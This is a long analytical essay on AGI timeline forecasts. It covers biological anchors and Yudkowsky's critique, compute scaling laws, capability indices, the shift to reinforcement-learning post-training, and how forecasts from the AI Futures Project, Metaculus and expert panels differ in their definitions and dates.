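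Combining all the anchors gave a 10% chance that someone could afford transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median estimate earlier, to 2040. She now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the remaining advances, and that training with short horizons might produce it. A reader quoted by Astral Codex Ten points out that she attributed these changes mainly to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people", rather than to new events.

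### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, rejected the whole approach. He wrote his criticism as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, and invented their replies. His simplest argument compares computation to energy. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, so the amount of computation a brain does is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive than the power it uses.

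He thinks the date depends on how much hardware is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware each level of knowledge would require. The available hardware follows a fairly smooth trend. Nobody has charted the relevant knowledge or knows how it translates into hardware requirements. The supply of hardware will eventually meet the falling requirement, but forecasters can't say when because they know only the supply trend.

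Cotra had assumed that the computation required would fall as methods improved, and Yudkowsky checked her rate against history. He calculated that it implied a reduction of about 50 times between 2006 and 2021, so a researcher using 2006 methods with 50 times the computation should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because researchers in 2006 could barely train networks more than a few layers deep, and extra computation hardly helped.

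He was also suspicious of the predicted date because it closely matched Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always put AI 30 years in the future. The report came out in 2020, and its median was around 2050.

The main reply is that Cotra was looking for a rough upper bound. Her report describes an expensive, brute-force way to build transformative AI. Once someone can afford to build it that way, someone probably will, unless a cheaper way has already been found. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, similarly wrote on his blog Cold Takes that the model doesn't pinpoint the most likely year, because a breakthrough in algorithms could bring the date forward and a shortage of training data for crucial tasks could push it back.

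This answers part of the objection. If the brute-force route works, a better method can only make AGI arrive sooner, even if it uses computation very differently. Yudkowsky doubted that brute force would work, and suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. He also conceded that there was "some justice" in a complaint he had imagined his opponents making, that he couldn't call the forecast both uninformative and too late.

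Events since then have favoured the brute-force route. Models have improved far beyond GPT-4, although developers also changed how they train them, so nobody has tested the exact design Yudkowsky had in mind. Scaling laws relate performance to training compute fairly well, and no such relationship exists for watts. Moravec had nothing like these laws in 1988, so the comparison with energy is a good argument against his forecast but a weaker one against Cotra's.

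Yudkowsky was right that researchers would find ways to use less computation sooner than the model assumed, though he didn't foresee which ones. He mentioned mixtures of experts, which nearly all large AI models now use, as a technique he didn't expect to succeed, and added that he wouldn't have mentioned it if he had thought it promising.

The reply leaves the date of AGI open, because an upper bound around 2052 is compatible with AGI in 2030 or 2045. The bound also doesn't show which chip generation will be enough.

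### Which input went wrong

By 2026 even Cotra's revised median of 2040 looked late to many forecasters. In his follow-up, Alexander argues that the structure of her model was sound but one input caused most of the error. She had assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but they improved by 200%.

The first number is consistent with her report, where the halving time of two to three years is equivalent to an improvement of 26 to 41% a year. The second, 200% a year, is the threefold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for pre-training, with a wide margin of error.

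Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Later research suggested that she should have assumed faster progress instead, because the study's target was easy. She had warned readers about this part of the model, writing, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends."

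Alexander says that effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, whereas Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected 3.6 times. That lower figure can't describe Cotra's whole forecast. By Astral Codex Ten's own account, the model had to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, and it took until 2052. The average growth must therefore have been

10^(12/32) ≈ 2.4 times a year

Multiplying her long-run assumptions about spending, prices and algorithms gives almost the same number. The 3.6 may apply to the early 2020s, when she expected spending to rise unusually fast.

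With this correction, algorithms account for only a little over half of the error in the growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how long it takes to cross twelve orders of magnitude from 2020 under different assumptions. It simplifies by treating each rate as constant, and is not a new run of Cotra's model.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Date |
|---|---|---|
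| Cotra's average | 2.4 times | 2052 |
| algorithms improve 68% a year, as Hernandez and Brown found | 3.1 times | about 2045 |
| algorithms improve 200% a year | 5.5 times | about 2036 |
| physical compute grows 3.6 times a year, algorithms as Cotra assumed | 4.7 times | about 2038 |
| both corrections | 10.7 times | about 2032 |

Correcting physical compute alone would have brought the date forward almost as much as correcting algorithms alone. Alexander is right that Cotra came close on spending in the early years, but she expected it to slow down after 2025, and it hadn't yet slowed. If physical compute slows sharply from 2029, as Nesov expects, the last date in the table becomes only about a year later, because most of the growth needed will already have happened by then.

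Alexander also cites John Crox, who updated Davidson's version of the model in 2025 and got AGI in 2030. Davidson had added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander attributes Crox's date to measured growth rates, but those rates only moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, Crox also reduced the compute required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He based that reduction on a guess that 2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admitted was hard to support with data. His 2030 date therefore depends partly on a judgement about how close AI already was to AGI, so it only weakly confirms the biological anchors.

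Alexander also treats horizons differently from Cotra, who defines a horizon as how long trainers wait for feedback. Alexander says the anchor with a horizon of seconds is "ruled out", because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours without being AGI. But a model trained on quick feedback may learn to do long tasks. Language models get feedback on every token in pre-training. If they can then do hours of work, the short-horizon anchor becomes more plausible, and the requirement may be thousands of times lower than the middle of Cotra's range. Alexander finds that the choice of anchor hardly matters, because a forecast that uses only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same dates as the full mixture. That is true of the middle of the range, but the short horizon alone gives a requirement of about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Training compute growing 10.7-fold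 a year from GPT-3's roughly 10^23 FLOP would reach that in 2027 or 2028.

Some readers doubted that a single bad input explains the error. One suggested that forecasters feel pressure to produce a reasonable-sounding date, and that Cotra might have adjusted something else if she had used a faster rate for algorithms. Alexander answered that she had only one suitable study. The reader replied that her 2022 revision listed about five reasons for an earlier date, none of which was simply a faster rate for algorithms, so she could have reached an earlier date in 2020 in other ways. Nobody can prove or rule out this suspicion, but users of the model do have a lot of freedom, because several defensible choices can each move the date by a decade.

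Cotra's anchors range from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP. Each new chip generation adds about half an order of magnitude, and Suleyman's five generations would add two to two and a half orders. Companies already had enough chips before he spoke if the human lifetime is the right comparison, but five more generations would hardly help if evolution is. Claiming that AGI needs two generations rather than five requires knowing how much computation it needs to within about a factor of 30, and no comparison with the brain is nearly that precise.

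## How closely capability has followed compute

Comparisons with the brain are too imprecise to show whether AGI needs two more chip generations or five. But developers also have a record of how much their models improved with more compute. If capability rises predictably with compute, they might be able to use that record to estimate how much more hardware AGI needs.

### Predicting a model's error

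The most regular relationship is between compute and a model's error in predicting text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted the formula introduced earlier, in which error depends on the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, the largest with just over 16 billion parameters, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a later attempt to replicate their work. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations because each parameter takes about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust it.

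The constants in the formula depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted them to Hoffmann and colleagues' results for C4, a public collection of web pages. With rounded values, the formula is

error = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1,488/D^0.353

The 1.87 is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

DeepMind used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model called Gopher. For that budget, the formula gives the lowest error at 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens. Each of the two fractions is then about 0.078, and the error is 2.025. With ten times as much compute, the error is lowest when both N and D are multiplied by the square root of 10, which gives about 220 billion parameters and 4.3 trillion tokens. Each fraction falls to 0.052, and the error falls to 1.973.

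The total error has fallen by less than 3%, because most of it is the floor. The part above the floor has fallen by a third, and each further tenfold increase in compute removes a third of what remains. Researchers often convert the error into perplexity, e^error, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In this example, ten times the compute lowers perplexity from 7.6 to 7.2, and no amount of compute could lower it below 6.5. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time and suggested using it to track progress.

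The formula describes existing runs better than it predicts much larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small runs and tested it on runs with 50 times as much compute. The formula fitted the data well when all the runs were included, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grew. Nesov's forecasts involve a similar gap, since his largest run for 2029 uses around 60 times as much compute as his largest for 2026.

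### From error to ability

The formula doesn't predict what a model can do, which is what users care about. The error it predicts is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens are easy to guess or unimportant. Two models can have the same average even if one is better at algebra and the other at French.

On long tasks, a small improvement in accuracy per step can also greatly increase the success rate. Suppose a hypothetical task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 98% to 99.5% would increase the share of attempts that succeed from 13% to 61%.

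Test scores rise less evenly with compute than error falls. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* compares training compute with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, a tenfold increase added about 17 points, but the scores were much more scattered. Neither trend can continue for long, because no model can score more than 100%.

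### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this ceiling by combining many benchmarks. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index score to its expected result on that test. Easy tests distinguish between weak models and hard tests between strong ones, so together they cover a much wider range than any single test. Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

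The table gives rounded scores from Epoch AI, except for GPT-6 Astra's, which comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Release | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | reference point |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 | 135 to 139 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 145 to 149 |
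| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | reference point |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 156 | 154 to 160 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159 to 166 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | not given |

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. Models that answer without first reasoning at length improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration on several measures around when reasoning models appeared. It also warns that the acceleration may be smaller for tasks whose results are hard to check.

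Comparing the index with training compute is harder because leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use. In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one reader noticed that the best open models seemed to need about a tenth of the compute of the best closed ones. Another participant guessed that this gap was mainly due to a lack of data on the closed models.

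Meta did publish such data for the three Llama families that Ho and colleagues used, so those families give a rough idea of the effect of compute alone. The last two columns are calculated from Epoch AI's scores.

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Ratio of training compute | Difference in index score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | 7 and 65 billion parameters | about 14 | 14 | 12 |
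| Llama 2 (2023) | 7 and 70 billion | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 8 and 405 billion | about 50 | 14 | 8 |

A tenfold increase in compute therefore raised scores by about 8 to 15 points. The newest family gained the least, but this is weak evidence of diminishing returns. Its smallest model's score has an interval of 104 to 121, so that family's gain per tenfold increase could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 points.

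These figures suggest that larger training runs explain only a minority of recent progress. According to Epoch AI, o3 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. At 8 to 15 points per tenfold increase, tripling training compute would add 4 to 7 points, but o3 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4. The rest must have come from better data and methods, reinforcement learning, and the extra compute o3 uses when it answers. This estimate assumes that results from Llama apply to OpenAI's models, but the gap is large enough that a fairly big error would not change the conclusion.

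### Separating compute from everything else

Companies that bought more compute also collected better data, hired more researchers and adopted better algorithms, usually in the same years. Anyone who compares scores with compute alone will therefore credit compute with gains that came from these other changes.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses a regression to relate benchmark scores to training compute, adjusting for each model's release period and developer. The adjustment for period measures progress shared across the industry, and the adjustment for developer measures the advantage of private methods. Shared progress explained only 3 to 10% of the differences in performance between models, while differences between developers explained 14 to 34%.

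The percentages depend on the sample. A sample with both tiny and enormous models makes compute look very important, because their compute varies so much. When the researchers looked only at small models, or only at large ones from major developers, the other factors explained more. A regression also can't separate the effects of two things that always change together. If a company doubles its compute and its research staff in the same year, its next model could be better for either reason.

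METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), the researchers estimated that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to the use of AI in research.

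The technology writer Naam offers other explanations for the acceleration in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. One is that Anthropic had been catching up with its competitors, which is easier than leading. He also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR admits that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Part of the acceleration appears only in unreleased models. Among released models, Epoch AI's index kept rising at its usual rate.

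### Did pre-training stall?

In late 2024, news reports quoted unnamed engineers at OpenAI and Meta who were disappointed by larger pre-training runs. Sutskever also thought pre-training had plateaued. Many people saw GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, as confirmation, because it was very large and expensive but didn't lead in programming. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which was "a big disaster" from the company's perspective.

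GPT-4.5 looks better on the index, where it scored 11 points higher than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that is between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 6 to 29 times as much as GPT-4. The gain is therefore 8 to 14 points per tenfold increase in compute, about the same as for the Llama families, so pre-training was still working roughly as well as before. But OpenAI also had two more years of improvements in data and algorithms, so the extra compute probably accounts for only part of the gain.

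GPT-4.5 was disappointing partly because competitors found ways to reach the same level with less compute. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It scored 141 on the index, 3 points more than GPT-4.5, after a pre-training run of roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, at least 40 times smaller than GPT-4.5's. Its developers may have benefited from text written by larger models, in which case Kimi K2 depended on more compute than that figure includes.

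### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the hardest case for the view that capability follows training compute. Earlier versions of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5's pre-training would have needed about 10^27 FLOP, according to *Transformer*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the index.

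Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make reinforcement learning work well in post-training. This produced the gain described earlier, equivalent to about ten times as much training compute. In Epoch AI's example, a company that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls these numbers rough because the saving depends on the benchmark and the data are limited.

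OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training on this scale requires a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive with a larger model, and high-quality problems, which take time to write. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in programming, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023.

This comparison counts only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that even in 2024, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. GPT-5 therefore shows that the size of the final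 run has become a poor guide to ability, but not that OpenAI could have made the same progress with fewer chips.

The rest of the industry made a similar shift. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, and that pre-training compute has since become a steadily worse indicator of capability.

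Epoch AI expected the old trend to return. By one estimate, companies were increasing the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Once post-training used as much compute as pre-training, tripling it would mean nearly doubling their whole budget, so Epoch AI thought the pace couldn't last for much more than a year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which fits the prediction but doesn't include a compute figure.

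### Ord's argument about cost

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the new methods are worse value for money than the scores suggest. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, he divides the improvement from reinforcement learning into two parts. One is the gain when answer length is fixed. The other comes from the model learning to use a much longer chain of reasoning well, which its owner has to pay for every time the model runs.

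On the hardest MATH problems, reinforcement learning raised the score by 6 percentage points at the same reasoning length. Letting the model reason for up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. On GPQA Diamond, training added 9 points at a fixed reasoning length, but most of the gain again came from longer reasoning, which took more than ten times the compute.

A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but it pays for reasoning on every query. Reasoning also has diminishing returns. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that the charts showing straight lines for reasoning models plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal step up in performance multiplies the compute needed. Simply sampling many answers and keeping the best can produce a similar line. The article guesses that OpenAI's first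 reasoning model did better than that, but says the published data hardly show it.

Ord (2025) adds in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning itself scales "surprisingly poorly" and that its benefits at a fixed answer length are too small to drive AI progress. Since he also thinks the growth of pre-training compute has stalled, he expects slower progress and later dates for advanced AI.

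Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to how Ord measures cost. Using a model for a task that takes a person a week should cost more than using it for one that takes an hour, just as the longer task costs an employer more. The post proposes measuring the model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If a new model does better at the same low fraction, the gain doesn't come from spending more on inference, even if the model uses more compute in total. This is a good objection to treating longer reasoning as a pure expense, but it is less relevant to Ord's MATH example, where the problems stayed the same and the cost per answer rose.

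Another reply is that the expense may be temporary. A developer can let a model reason for a long time, keep the correct answers and train the next model to reach them more directly. Prices in 2026 support this view. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matched September's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. This compares prices, not compute, and OpenAI can set its prices as it likes, but a change in profit margin would not normally explain all of a sevenfold reduction in under three months.

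The slowdown Ord expected hasn't happened yet. *METR time horizons now 10x year* similarly predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the compute budget. By November 2026 the index had not slowed. But the prediction extends through 2027, and the index can't distinguish between continuing gains from reinforcement learning and new gains from larger pre-training runs.

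### What the systems of 2026 can do

METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success in early 2026. Leading models' horizons had been doubling about every four months. Naam also cites a rule of thumb that every five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling. At 14 points a year, that gives a doubling every 4.3 months, which is about the same pace. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal index and put the strongest models' horizon at 30 to 40 hours by late 2026, though nobody has measured that directly.

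A model with a 4-hour horizon can't necessarily do half a day of anyone's job. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the particular code or problem, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. METR's original tasks were also limited to those a computer could mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from an updated set of tasks, which Newsroom America summarises in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

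GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of success on tests. It scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games that measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions as people. This is some evidence against Sutskever's view that models learn much less efficiently than people. But the result depended on a "Provider Adapter", software around the model that other developers couldn't use. Astra scored 62.7% with the neutral software that ARC Prize, the test's organiser, provides for every model. ARC Prize points out that its puzzles are closed and predictable, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a system is AGI.

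OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, and that it has helped solve long-standing open problems. Lee breaks the index down by subject and gives Astra 170 points in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

AI agents perform much worse in companies' own records of ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, but only 25% when they wrote code for the systems that run finished models.

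From such data, Naam calculates that agents at Google reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes, and agents at OpenAI on tasks of about 16 minutes. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the index would be about 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. The difference between specialists and METR's testers explains a factor of ten at most, so benchmarks still overstate the length of real tasks that agents can complete by a factor of three or four. Naam also concludes that progress on real work is much slower than the benchmarks imply. This holds at his 80% threshold, but at OpenAI the success rate on the longest tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

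In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of the best models on the work of Epoch AI's own employees. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the index. A system can therefore lead on nearly every benchmark and still not be good enough to replace a person in one small research organisation.

### What a chip generation is worth

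OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex on GB200 racks, and many other 2026 systems used chips of the same class, so they partly test Suleyman's claim that AGI can't be done on GB200s. Brockman thinks people will look back and say that AGI arrived around this time, possibly with GPT-6 Astra, which would contradict Suleyman's claim. But the failures that OpenAI, METR and Hong describe suggest that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026 under Suleyman's newer definition, AI that is "as good as most people at most things".

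But those failures can't prove him right, because a better training method might do much more with the same racks in 2028 than developers had managed by 2026. A single human-level system on GB200s would be enough to refute his claim.

The index gives a rough idea of how much a new chip generation contributes. The GB200 does 16-bit arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as the H100. A developer who switched to GB200s and trained the same kind of model on the same number of chips for the same time would use 2.5 times the compute, which would add about 3 to 6 points, going by the Llama families. By comparison, the best score rises by about 27 points in the 23 months that usually separate two Nvidia chip families. Suleyman's five generations, which would increase compute about 25-fold at constant spending, would add 11 to 21 points, or 10 to 18 months of progress at the recent rate.

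Most of the progress measured by the index has thus come from something other than faster chips in the final training run. Some of that progress still came from hardware, because reinforcement learning, long reasoning and experiments all use a lot of compute. The first two also depend on how quickly a rack can read its memory, which the comparison between Llama models leaves out. If future gains come mainly from those methods, a new rack could add considerably more than 6 points.

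## How compute enters the forecasts, and why the dates differ

Faster chips, bigger clusters and better algorithms all make AI more capable, so forecasters usually combine them into a single measure called effective compute. They estimate how much effective compute human-level AI needs, project how fast it will grow, and find the year when it reaches that level. The most detailed forecasts from 2026 also account for AI speeding up its own development, which affects their dates more than the chip roadmap does.

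### From Davidson's model to the AI Futures model

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model was the forerunner of these forecasts. Davidson based the compute requirement on Cotra's biological anchors, then divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, some easier to automate than others. His best guess was that AI able to do every task needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them. Between those two points, AI does a growing share of the research. This research produces better algorithms and chips, which increase effective compute and let AI take over more tasks. But each improvement takes more research to find than the last. With Davidson's settings, AI could do every task by about 2040.

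Epoch AI's GATE model of 2025 treats the requirement and automation in much the same way, but adds a simulated economy whose investors decide how much to spend on compute according to what automation earns. The model therefore calculates the growth of spending instead of assuming it. Epoch AI offers GATE mainly as a tool for exploring assumptions, so it has no headline date to compare with the others.

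Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, released its own model around the beginning of 2026. Its first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model also includes "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. This skill is valuable because experiments use scarce chips. If research taste improves quickly enough as effective compute grows, progress can keep accelerating with no additional chips. Eli Lifland, who co-authored the model, originally chose settings that gave this a 38% chance.

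The hardest input to estimate is the effective compute an automated coder needs. The first estimate used METR's time horizons. It started with a guess at how long a task an automated coder could handle, then calculated how much effective compute would take the trend that far. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the result as far too sensitive to one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. Changing that setting can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33 and predicts 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032.

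In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors prefer the other, which uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version takes only three numbers. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and five months for the quantity (uplift − 1) to double:

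months = 5 × log2((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives about May 2028. But the current uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study of programmers, which would push the date back to spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggest that (uplift − 1) doubles about every three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. The authors suspect that employees overestimate how much AI helps them.

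The simplified version does not include compute. It works only if whatever has driven uplift so far continues, including data centre construction. The full model uses uplift to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, so a slowdown in hardware would make its forecast date later.

Brendan Halstead and Lifland then adjust the model's output by judgement. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland usually moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model, which he thinks worked well with an earlier version.

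Even so, their dates have moved a lot. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the forecasters were somewhat more confident because their three methods gave similar dates. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put only a 50% chance on this before 2029. The November update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development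 down.

### Forecasts without a compute model

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks a panel of AI experts when they expect AGI, without requiring them to use a model. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance would reach 50% only after that.

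Metaculus combines the predictions of anyone who wants to take part. In July 2026 its median was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI system and October 2032 for a general one. Its forecasters may consider compute trends, but the published median doesn't include their reasons, so nobody can update it by changing an input.

Some forecasts don't define what they predict. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". The Korean blogger Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that nobody will be able to grade it. The report's previous ten predictions had definite conditions, and Benaich counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

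Forecasters who expected faster progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late. But people can underestimate progress on tests and still be right that AGI is far away, because the tests may not cover the hardest parts of ordinary work.

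### What each forecast counts as success

The dates in the table come from different months of 2024 to 2026, and they answer different questions.

| Forecast | What the system must do | Physical work | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, automated coder | be worth more to an AI company than all its human programmers | no | Kokotajlo's median in April 2026: mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, superhuman AI researcher | be worth more than the best human researchers working without AI | no | probably 2027 |
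| AI Futures Project, "top-expert-dominating" AI | beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks | no | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | beat the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | no | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | pass a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game | no | August 2028 |
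| Metaculus, general AI | pass a harder Turing test, knowledge tests and coding tests, and assemble a model car | yes | October 2032 |
| Suleyman in 2024 | do well wherever a person can be trained | yes | late 2029 to late 2031 |
| Suleyman in 2026 | be as good as most people at most things | no | none given |
| Dettmers | do everything people do | yes | never |

(In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation.)

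The two Metaculus medians are the clearest evidence of how much physical work affects the forecasts, because they come from the same site at the same time. They are just over four years apart. Systems in 2026 already do very well on knowledge and coding tests, so much of the gap is probably due to the requirement that a robot build the car. The harder Turing test must also account for some of it, so four years is an upper estimate of the effect of physical work on Metaculus forecasts.

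Removing physical work from the definition of AGI would have a much larger effect for Dettmers, because only his argument about hardware would remain. Suleyman removed it from his definition between 2024 and 2026 but gave no date for AGI under the new definition, so his forecasts don't show how much difference the change made.

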